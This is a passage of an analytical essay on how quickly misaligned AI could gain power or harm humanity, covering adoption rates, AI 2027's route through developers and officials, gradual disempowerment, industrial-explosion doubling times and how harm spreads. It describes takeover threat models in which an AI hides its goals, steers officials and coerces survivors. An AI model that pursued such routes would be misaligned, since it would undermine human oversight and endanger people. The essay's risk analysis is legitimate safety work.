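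*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, examines the essay's assumption that each advance in AI must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. Under that assumption, slow institutions would delay new capabilities as well as their effects. The past year is evidence against it, at least in software and AI research, where capabilities have accelerated even though business adoption was still low a year ago. *AI is not normal technology* objects more generally, accepting that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denying that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. On this view, a few slow years are weak evidence that the following years will also be slow.

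Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.

### What businesses have done so far

The US Census Bureau's business survey, which covers 1.2 million firms, is one of the largest sources on AI adoption. *How much are US firms using AI tools* (December 2025) cited it as evidence that adoption was lower than the talk about AI suggested. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used survey results released in November 2025, weighting firms by number of employees, to estimate that only 11% of Americans were using AI at work, down one percentage point. Use had fallen sharply at the largest companies.

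The survey asks firms whether they have used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks, so it may miss firms that use AI only occasionally or for other work. The figures date from late 2025, and adoption may have changed substantially since.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies that profits will lag adoption, as productivity lagged electrification. But profit is a poor measure of how much authority AI has, because a bank that let an AI decide every loan application might make the same profit as before.

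Time saved with AI doesn't always help a firm as a whole. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the tasks that AI takes over are rarely bottlenecks, because earlier technology has already sped them up. Quicker coding, for instance, helps less if people still have to test the software and decide what to build. A firm that wants more from AI will therefore eventually want to hand over the testing and some of those decisions too.

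Some tests measure whether AI can do whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In the paper that introduced it, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that score is a poor guide to what they can do now. A much higher score now would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI does well on exam-style tests but much worse on real work, although freelance projects require less unwritten knowledge than permanent jobs.

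How often an AI has to succeed before it is useful depends on the cost of checking. Say a firm gives every project to an AI that costs almost nothing, pays a person to check the result, and has a human redo the failures. If the AI succeeds with probability $p$, and checking costs a fraction $c$ of what the human would charge for the whole project, the firm saves money when

$$c + (1 - p) < 1, \quad \text{that is, when } c < p$$

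If an AI succeeds at 2.5% of projects, using it is worthwhile only if checking its work costs less than 2.5% of the project's cost. If it succeeded 40% of the time, checking could cost up to 40%. A client can judge a logo in seconds, so using AI for logos may have become worthwhile long ago, while checking an engineering calculation can take nearly as long as doing it. Adoption could therefore be very uneven, with some kinds of work changing within months and others staying the same for years.

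The firm saves $p - c$ on each project, so checking less also saves it money. The mistakes it misses may later cost it more than it saved. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if a person has to approve every action, either the person tends to approve them without proper checks or a less safe competitor wins. They recommend audits, automatic monitoring and strict limits on what each AI can access, all of which cost less than reviewing everything.

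### Medicine as a test of the safety argument

American hospitals are adopting AI quickly, even though medicine would be expected to be one of the slow fields. According to City Journal, the number of clinical AI systems approved by the Food and Drug Administration rose from roughly 40 to more than 1,200 in ten years, which is a doubling about every two years. *The deployment has already happened* cites a count of about 250 active AI tools at CommonSpirit Health, a chain with more than 150 hospitals. Kaiser Permanente uses AI in 40 hospitals to take notes during appointments.

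Most of this gives AI little authority. Most of the approved systems help doctors read scans, and note-taking tools don't treat patients. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The survey is old given how fast AI changes, but the distinction between using AI and consulting it on a diagnosis still matters.

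Regulators could give AI more authority in stages. Suppose a regulator let an AI prescribe a few low-risk drugs by itself. A doctor would have to approve every prescription for the first 200 patients, then check only a sample after that.

Such a scheme would limit what the AI may prescribe, but its stages would depend on the number of patients rather than on elapsed time. At 20 patients a day, close supervision would end after ten days. If the regulator used the same scheme for other drugs, it might take years to grant each new permission, and the AI might then complete the stages in less than two weeks. So far, the evidence from medicine supports Narayanan and Kapoor on scope more than on speed.

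### A route that needs only a few users

A misaligned AI might need to influence only the company that developed it and a few senior officials, who all have strong reasons to use the best AI available. How quickly hospitals and ordinary firms adopt AI may therefore matter less.

In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI stays with its developer instead of escaping. Eli Lifland explained why on AXRP in August 2026. He said an escaped AI could seize only a few chips without anyone noticing, so the AIs still inside the companies would soon outpace it. Every copy it made would also increase the chance that somebody found it and rallied people against it. Inside the company, the AI already has chips, and people bring it their decisions. Lifland thinks it could be making nearly all of the company's strategic decisions within months, because it would obviously be better at them than the humans.

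Government would probably follow more slowly. Lifland expects senior people in the executive branch to notice how much more productive AI users are and feel pressure to copy them. The AI can then steer the people who run the institutions, even if the institutions themselves don't change.

Slow diffusion hardly delays the first half of this route, because an AI company can use its own AI before it is a finished product, its work is already digital, and its staff understand the technology better than anyone. The second half faces more obstacles because governments have procurement rules and secrecy laws, but a minister can ask an AI for advice without first reorganising a ministry. Hybrid corn and factory motors had to spread through millions of fields and thousands of buildings, while this route could depend on a few hundred people. Business surveys can't measure how quickly those people are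 adopting AI, so the delay might be months or several years.

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this kind of takeover is that they expect AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise persuasion tests in which people lose nothing by agreeing, or at most a £20 bonus. Lifland's route could still work even if their prediction is correct, because officials who take advice that has worked well for them believe they are serving their own interests. They may be right about every decision except the few that matter to the AI.

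Their case for technical controls is stronger. An AI that can see only what its task requires, and that can't carry out its own recommendations, has much less opportunity to take over. They also expect market forces to favour such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. That pressure would restrain an error-prone AI, but a misaligned AI waiting for its chance would try to make very few errors, and the better it performed, the more its employer would lose by restricting it.

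In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan explained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument from slow diffusion concerns jobs and the economy. Their argument about misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A misaligned AI that attacks on its own initiative does not need to either. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that slow business adoption proves a takeover must be decades away.

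Having several leading AI companies would make the narrow route harder. If three were equally advanced, a misaligned AI at one of them might advise only a third of the government, and officials could use the other two companies' AIs to look for signs of trouble. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely than *AI 2027* assumed, but also suspects that a government would end up trusting one supplier's AI far more than the others. In that case, the misaligned AI would have perhaps a one-in-three chance of being the one it trusted most. Rival AIs would also offer little protection if they were misaligned too and could strike a deal.

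### Dependence that builds up without an attack

People could also lose control even if no AI tries to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them, as employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. Once AI can do the work more cheaply, that need disappears, and institutions have less reason to do what people want.

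*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this would happen in the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, AI would replace workers and then take over the decisions of managers and investors. In culture, it would produce more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. The state would become an efficient bureaucracy that AI runs and citizens can no longer influence. Each change would make the others worse. For example, a government funded by taxes from AI companies could ignore its citizens because it wouldn't depend on their wages, and it could use AI to shape their opinions in new ways before they organise against it.

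The obvious objection is that if humans own all the AIs, the profits still go to humans, as Rob Wiblin points out in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, develops this objection. It argues that if AIs receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs receive wages, companies can make so many copies that competition drives those wages down to the cost of running a computer, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%.

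The notes conclude that without misalignment, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among humans. They estimate that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. They argue that it is hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could gradually lose power while truthful AIs were warning them about it.

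If 10,000 owners and officials kept their power and everyone else lost theirs, more than 99.999% of humanity would have lost its influence. This wouldn't be disempowerment in the strict sense, because humanity as a whole would still control its future, and the AI wouldn't be to blame. But the other 8.3 billion people might find it hard to tell their situation apart from disempowerment by an AI.

Duvenaud answers the ownership objection by arguing that competition can defeat people even when their AIs serve them faithfully. For example, an AI might truthfully tell its owner that it could build a far more profitable successor, but with a 10% chance that the successor would be misaligned. An owner with ruthless competitors might accept that risk. If the risks were independent, the chance that ten such upgrades would all produce aligned successors would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

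Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its developer approves of could still help build a society that most people would hate. If "aligned" means that AI reliably protects everyone's deeper interests, the problem is solved by definition. The most convincing version of the threat in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* assumes AI that is aligned in a sense between these two. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies in several rival blocs compete for customers, and people come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the risks. People who prefer honest AI use AI less, start fewer companies and slowly lose their share of the economy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that such half-aligned AI would last, since people would have millions of superintelligent AIs working on alignment for years.

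Slow adoption delays gradual disempowerment almost year for year, because the harm comes from widespread dependence on AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deep change takes decades, gradual disempowerment will take decades too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can study the problem as it develops and respond much better then than they could today, whereas a takeover might leave them no time. But responding gets harder as dependence grows. For example, a government that has replaced its experienced officials with AI can't simply turn the AI off.

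Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios leave out resistance almost entirely. Kulveit's account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms pile up until society collapses, include only feedback loops that make matters worse. Nobody in either account organises against the change or reverses it. Jedlička finds this implausible given how societies have treated earlier technologies, and expects AI to spread at different speeds in different political systems. That would make it harder for AI to reach 95% of humanity by this route, since some countries might refuse to follow the others.

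Resistance could also make events more sudden. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect powerful AI, whether or not it arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, a government might rush to put AI in charge of its defences because it believes its rivals are about to.

### Does conflict make institutions hurry?

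Jedlička's point about expectations matters most in wartime, when waiting can seem more dangerous than making a mistake. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which the great powers don't fight each other directly. They suggest that time pressure and scarce resources could lead the warring parties to deploy AI before knowing it is safe, especially if safety measures make it slower or less capable. They also think these wars will probably speed up military competition in AI by showing other countries what the technology can do.

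Poor and unstable countries tend to get new technology late, but war may lead them to adopt AI before others. A state that has lost many of its trained officials has more reason to let AI replace them. Kempkey and colleagues describe fragile states using AI for intelligence, coordination and decisions because too few humans are left to do the work. A misaligned system in that role would have a lot of information and autonomy, and few people could check on it.

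The paper also gives the counter-argument. Commanders want weapons and advisers that behave predictably, so they may reject an AI they can't rely on even if it is faster. AI could also support the remaining officials without replacing them, and it could make some dangers easier to detect. The balance depends on how much performance an army would have to give up for safety, which nobody knows for future systems. Kempkey and colleagues call the link between conflict and loss of control the most speculative part of their work and don't try to quantify it. The link also applies only if smaller states and armed groups can get highly capable AI.

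Their reasoning gives some support to *AI 2027*, in which the American military, fearing China, overcomes its slow procurement within about two years. A rivalry between great powers would create the same pressure to hurry. But those powers also have more officials, more money for testing and more to lose from an AI that fails, so they are better able to wait. Hurrying is most likely if each side believes that a short lead in AI would decide the conflict, because even a careful government would then fear that it could lose during a year of testing.

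## Whether an AI must first build robots and factories

A government could let an AI make every decision while people still ran the power stations. AI Impacts argued that an AI that killed everyone too soon would also destroy itself, because its chips need electricity and spare parts that people supply.

If that is right, no AI could safely kill everyone until it had an industrial base that ran without people, so the time needed to build one would be the minimum time to extinction. The argument depends on the assumptions that the AI must have the base before it acts, that building it takes years, and that people would notice in time to stop it.

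### Whether the base has to come first

At minimum, an AI has to keep its existing chips running until it can make new ones. If it inherited ten times as many chips as it needed to run at once, each chip lasted five to seven years in use, and the spares kept well in storage, it could use them in turn for fifty years or more. Power would also be easier to find, because hardly anyone else would be using it. Something would still have to refuel the power stations and replace failed parts, but that takes far less labor than a chip industry does.

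An AI that acted early might never manage to rebuild the chip industry. Supply chains for advanced technology are long and easily disrupted, and the death of most people would disrupt them more than anything in history. A few robots with a field of solar panels would probably wear out long before they could make a chip. The AI would be gambling that it could rebuild in time, which makes sense only if waiting looks worse, for example because people are about to shut it down or train a rival.

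*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* website, argues that a superintelligence could seize the machines people have already built and use existing robots to build better robot factories. It adds that humans "started out naked on the savannah" and built a technological civilisation from nothing. That comparison doesn't help estimate how quickly an AI could do the same, since humans took tens of thousands of years. Existing industry would give an AI a real head start, but most of it is designed to rely on human operators for tasks such as loading machine tools.

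People could also do the physical work. *One does not simply replace the humans*, an essay about what an AI would need in the physical world, calls them the best physical agents an AI could have. It argues that they will maintain the AI's infrastructure for money or out of ideological commitment, and that the more useful the AI is to their economy, the more of it they will build. An engineer can keep a power station running without knowing that it supplies a misaligned AI.

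All of this would be harder after a catastrophe, because money buys little when shops are empty and survivors might guess who was responsible. The AI could still coerce them, as Clymer's U3 does by offering medicine in exchange for surrender. Eli Lifland said on AXRP that an AI might try this if it couldn't yet support itself, but he thinks it looks harder than staying inside the company. Coerced workers can also sabotage the equipment they maintain. The essay calls humans unreliable, and concludes that cooperating with them would be desirable even for an AI that eventually wanted to manage without them.

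An AI that can use human labour may not need to build robots first, but it does need many living humans. This limits how soon it could kill everyone, but not how soon it could rule everyone, because an AI in charge of a government could have people keep running the power grid.

### Whether people would notice

People would probably notice an AI making its own chips, as AI Impacts expects, but they might welcome it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects investors to put large sums into robots as soon as AI can do human cognitive work. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of somebody paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and the cost of running the AI, but few factory owners would turn the robot down even if those expenses tripled the payback time.

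In *AI 2027*, the factories are built openly, and the AI hides only its goals. Noticing the factories would help people who already suspected the AI, since they could insist on keeping human staff in the power stations and chip plants. An owner who trusted the AI would see those staff only as an expense.

### How fast an economy could copy itself

The remaining assumption, that the base would take years, depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once robots and AI can build more robots and factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide it into three stages:

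| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People who follow detailed instructions from AI | Output grows about tenfold within a few years |
| Robot factories | Robots that build more robots and factories | One doubling a year, with today's physical technology |
| Nanotechnology | Tiny machines that assemble products from molecules | One doubling every few days or weeks |

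A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so if "a few years" means three or four, each doubling in the human stage takes roughly a year as well. That stage can begin without new machines because AI can tell an unskilled worker through an earpiece which bolt to tighten, making one good engineer's knowledge available on every building site at once. Growth has to slow once all the available workers are busy and well directed. Robots remove that limit because factories can make more of them.

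In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill think the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second robot factory built to the same design produces as much as the first, while discovering the same algorithm twice gains nothing.

The estimate for nanotechnology is much more speculative than the others. It rests partly on the example of living things, which copy themselves in days or weeks, but nobody has built an industrial machine that does. Shortages of material or energy would also soon stop growth at that speed, since output that doubles every week rises a thousandfold in ten weeks.

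Binder has a more careful basis for the yearly doubling. Every five years the US government surveys what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder took the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, replaced the workers with robots and chips that the economy also has to produce, and assumed that all output went into building more capacity. Using the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow, Binder found that it would double roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years allowing for construction time.

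Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it gave half its output to people and reinvested the other half.

These speeds are for an economy that is already automated, and getting there takes longer. Binder expects the whole economy's production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

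Binder calls a few years of slow uptake a "rounding error", since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for estimating when the explosion will happen, but those few years could be half the time people would have after such an AI arrived.

Binder also points out that a few tasks AI can't do would hardly slow growth. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But an AI that wanted independence would still need those workers, because even an economy twenty times the size of today's would stop if they stopped working.

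### Cars, tanks and algae

*AI 2027* describes a robot economy that doubles in about a year, or faster while it can trade with the human economy. It supports this rate with comparisons to human industry and to living things. During the Second World War, car factories switched to making planes and tanks. A modern car plant makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours.

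The wartime comparison is good evidence about how fast output of one product can rise. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, found that American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, doubling about every eight months. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, though building that industry took four years even with enormous government funding. But the comparison is weaker evidence for sustained doubling, because a war economy grows partly by taking factories, steel and workers from other uses, which it can do only once.

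A car plant's weight is also a generous measure, because the plant buys its steel, glass and electronics from other firms and cars can't build a car plant. Binder's method includes the mines, power stations and chip factories, as a fair test would, and still produces an estimate close to a year. The *AI 2027* figure is therefore reasonable for a fully automated economy, even though the comparison behind it is loose.

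Living things show that faster copying is physically possible. *AI 2027* imagines robots that resemble indigestible algae, doubling twice a day until they cover the oceans in two months. At that rate, a single cell a hundredth of a millimetre across would need about 82 doublings, or six weeks, to cover the oceans one layer deep. Real algae can double in about a day, but they don't cover the oceans, partly because animals eat them and partly because they run out of nutrients. Indigestible algae would still be limited by nutrients.

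### From 12 million robots to 830 million

Doubling times can be turned into dates with a simple example. A year of production at the rate *AI 2027* reaches by the end of 2028, a million robots a month, gives 12 million. One robot for every ten people on Earth would be 830 million, and the number of doublings between the two is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{830}{12} \approx 6.1$$

| Time per doubling | Time to 830 million robots |
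|---|---|
| 2 years | About 12 years |
| 1 year | About 6 years |
| 1 year at first, then each doubling takes 80% as long as the last | About 3.7 years |
| 3 months | About 18 months |

Starting with twice as many robots would save only one doubling. The doubling time matters far more than the starting number, and it is also the number people know least about.

One robot per ten people is a measure of how much physical work AI could do without people, not of how many people it has affected. The robots could all be in a desert making solar panels, while a much smaller number could affect more people by running the police in every capital. An AI might be self-sufficient well before reaching that ratio.

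### Robots in 2026

Actual growth has been much slower for factory robots and, from a tiny base, faster for humanoids. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Going from 5 million to 830 million would take 7.4 doublings, or about half a century at the recent pace.

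Denain and Rivière estimate output for several kinds of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

The world already makes about four million robots a month if vacuum cleaners are included, four times the figure in *AI 2027*. The robots' ability to do the work of a mechanic or a builder matters more than their number. Humanoids get the most attention because they could use tools and buildings designed for people, but Binder expects many working robots to look like arms, cranes and excavators.

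Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robots. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites one research firm's worldwide figure of 19,100 and another's of more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another industry body put China's total at more than 40,000. Shipments are growing so fast that a twofold difference between counts equals about six months of growth.

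In its newest figures, the market research firm Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first three quarters (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 54,000. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley had raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000.

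Most of these machines don't do ordinary work. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports that IDC, another research firm, found that 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data. That was down from about 84% in 2025, so working uses are growing. But the growth in total shipments may not continue once laboratories and performance companies have the robots they want.

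IDC forecasts more than 750,000 humanoid robots a year by 2030, 50% more than it previously forecast. Starting from about 54,000 in 2026, the annual number would have to roughly double every year. AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) reports a longer-range forecast by Berg Insight. To get there from IDC's 2030 figure, the annual number would have to double about every two years. Both forecasts could be right for an ordinary market but far too low if AI suddenly learned to do most manual work.

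Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, demand becomes almost unlimited, and ordinary human managers run the expansion. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five to ten million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. *AI 2027* reaches 12 million robots a year two years sooner, but a superintelligence is in charge and the robots don't have to be humanoid. Human industry probably couldn't match that pace, so the difference has to come from better management, easier designs or robots that help to build robots. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the last of these because it would matter only after the first large waves of production.

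### What could slow the doublings

The parts most likely to run short first are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a humanoid robot's joints. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, or fewer if the robots had very dexterous hands. Better software can reduce the need for such hands, since a robot with good control can do delicate work with a simple gripper. A superintelligence could probably also design robots that need fewer scarce parts.

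The time needed to build a factory varies. A robot factory in China can be ready in six to nine months, while a comparable project in most Western countries takes two years or more. Steel and concrete are the same in both places, so much of the Western delay must come from organisation, skills and rules, all of which an AI could help with. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months, even in the United States.

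Permits are slow because people choose to make them slow, and in *AI 2027* governments waive the rules inside the special zones. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain because the build-out would move to the next state or country, where the profits would be huge. An AI could speed that up by lobbying, but it can't bypass a permit office while the police still enforce the office's decisions. Slow permitting may be the most useful way to gain time, provided several countries adopt it together.

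Chip production would probably be harder to expand quickly than reducer production, because chips require clean rooms and nanometre precision, while reducers need only micrometre tolerances and no clean room. In Binder's model, making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the growth rate, because they are a small part of total output. But if only one company can make a necessary machine and needs three years to expand, paying ten times the price won't make the machine available immediately, and the shortage wouldn't show up in an average over 402 industries. An AI could design a simpler process or chips that older plants can make, but it would then have to get that process working in a real factory.

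Energy and minerals limit growth however intelligent an AI is. An AI can find ore more efficiently, but the amount in the ground is fixed, and smelting aluminium requires a minimum amount of energy. These limits are some way off, however. Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining do little to slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that chose not to burn fossil fuels would double about every two years instead of every year, given today's costs for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Better designs could recover some of that speed.

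An AI that checks every weld and predicts failures would have fewer accidents than a human company growing at the same rate. But in a robot economy that doubles every year, half the equipment is always less than a year old, and a design fault might not show until thousands of factories share it. Lifland also mentions solar flares, which could damage even a perfectly run power grid.

Once the easier delays are gone, physical experiments may limit how fast an AI could build robots and factories. Running a gearbox for 10,000 hours to see whether it wears out takes about 14 months. Engineers can test a hundred at once, or run them hotter to speed up the wear, but the hotter tests are only reliable if heat causes the same kind of wear as time. A superintelligence would choose better tests and learn more from each, but it would still have to test how a new material ages if nobody had measured anything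 relevant.

We can estimate how much time an AI would save by learning more from each test using Wright's law, the pattern that manufacturers usually get better at making something each time their total past production doubles. Suppose robots run by human-level AI could double their numbers every month only after the world had built 100 billion of them. If superintelligence learned ten times as much from every robot, it would reach monthly doubling after 10 billion. That skips 3.3 doublings of total production, which could save three years or more if each took a year, but the AI would still have to build the first 10 billion robots.

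## How fast harm spreads to people who do not use AI

An AI could harm people who have never used AI by disrupting food deliveries, starting a war, damaging the climate or spreading a disease, and it could do so without building robots. How fast the harm spread would depend mostly on which of these the AI did.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways infrastructure can fail on a large scale. Several services may share a weakness and fail together, or one failure may cause the next, as when a power cut shuts down the phone masts that repair crews rely on. If many services ran on the same AI, they would be more likely to share a weakness. A subsistence farmer might barely notice if card payments stopped, but would suffer if food aid did.

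War can reach whole populations in a day, because governments decide for everybody they rule. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were also at war. Those five empires ruled roughly two fifths of humanity. The war took more than four years to kill about 1% of the world's people. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that military AI could leave leaders less time to check information and think. Automated systems and frightened officials might then together escalate a crisis, even if no AI had decided to start a war.

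Disease takes months to spread around the world, but it can do so without governments or machines. Environmental damage can be slower still. A long-lived gas released in one country mixes through the atmosphere within a year or two, so it reaches everyone, but the harm may build up over decades.

### Fast spread and limited harm

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, appeared on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within 10 minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. These numbered at least 75,000, well under 1% of the computers then online.

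Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. Network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This eased congestion but saved almost no computers, because the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones.

Slammer carried no destructive code, but the congestion it caused led to cancelled flights and broken cash machines. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would have been far worse if the worm had been built to do damage or had attacked more popular software. A slower worm can still spread more widely. Code Red, a worm from 2001, took 37 minutes to double its infections but reached more than 359,000 machines, more than Slammer did.

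On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, which Microsoft put at less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, so the failure affected many people who had never heard of CrowdStrike. Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't installed it yet, but technicians had to repair many of the others by hand. Nearly all were working again within about a week.

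COVID-19 reached far more people but spread far more slowly. In October 2020, about ten months after the first known cases, a World Health Organization official estimated that roughly a tenth of humanity had caught the virus. *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2* (Barber, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) put the share at 43.9% (range 39.9% to 46.9%) by 14 November 2021. The paper combined data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths with antibody surveys, because each alone gives a distorted picture.

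For most of that period, there were between 3 million and 17 million infections a day. At that pace, and ignoring repeat infections, the virus would have taken between one and five months to infect the additional 470 million or so people needed to reach half of humanity.

The virus spread unevenly. By November 2021, it had infected more than 70% of people in 40 countries, but fewer than 20% in 39 others. Sub-Saharan Africa, which has some of the world's poorest internet access, had the highest rate, at 79 infections per 100 people. The region comprising South-East Asia, East Asia and Oceania had 13 per 100, and several governments there had closed their borders and isolated the sick. Barber and colleagues suggest that government policies and differences in immunity help explain the gaps between countries.

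The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, equal to 0.2% of humanity. The virus infected about 200 times as many people as it killed. In all three cases, the number of people affected was a poor guide to how severe the harm was.

Something that spreads widely can also do severe harm. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in about five years. Slammer's author left out destructive code, CrowdStrike was trying to protect its customers, and a virus has no aims. None of these cases involved an intelligent opponent trying to do as much harm as possible, so they are better evidence of how quickly something can spread than of how much harm it could do.

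### Why half is much easier to reach than everyone

The Slammer worm needed about 16 doublings to spread from one computer to 75,000. If each doubling had taken 8.5 seconds, it would have reached them all in under two and a half minutes, but it took about ten minutes to infect 90% of them. It slowed down because its copies clogged the network and increasingly contacted machines that were already infected.

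Similarly, anything that spreads by chance contact increasingly reaches people it has already reached. Late in an outbreak, most of the people a sick person meets have already caught the disease. By November 2021, about 410 million of the 3.8 billion COVID-19 infections, or 11%, were reinfections.

The logistic curve used earlier for AI adoption also describes this slowdown. Suppose that a harm starts with one person, and that everyone in the world is equally likely to meet everyone else. Under this curve, the ratio of people reached to people not reached doubles at a steady rate. The number of doublings needed to reach a share $s$ of a population of $N$ people is about

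$$n = \log_2 N + \log_2 \frac{s}{1-s}$$

With 8.3 billion people and an invented doubling time of five days, the dates are:

| Share reached | People not yet reached | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 billion | 149 |
| 50% | 4.15 billion | 165 |
| 95% | 415 million | 186 |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 231 |
| All but one person | 1 | 330 |

For almost five months the harm seems to affect few people, and then it spreads from a tenth of humanity to half in 16 days. Spreading from half to all but one person takes as long as reaching the first half did. If the number of people affected had kept doubling without slowing down, the harm would have reached everyone by day 165.

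Reaching everyone is harder in a real population because people don't mix evenly, and some live on islands or in remote settlements. Some people are also immune, and others protect themselves once they learn of the danger. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships away, and nobody there died of the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let one land and lost about a fifth of its people. If isolation lasts long enough, it can prevent a community from being infected at all, rather than just delaying it.

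Immunity is less dependable. Barber and colleagues found no clear level of population immunity at which COVID-19 would stop spreading by itself, although people often assume that diseases have one. Even where 80% of people had some immunity, transmission didn't drop abruptly. New variants could infect people who had already been ill, and people probably took fewer precautions as they became less afraid.

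Harm that doesn't depend on contact may not slow down as it reaches the most isolated people. A change in the atmosphere, for example, would affect people on remote islands along with everyone else. Harm may also keep spreading quickly if an AI directs it. The AI could search for the last survivors, but it would need working machines or willing people to do so.

An AI might be able to cause human extinction without directly killing the last survivors. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

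### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The most detailed public study of this problem is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

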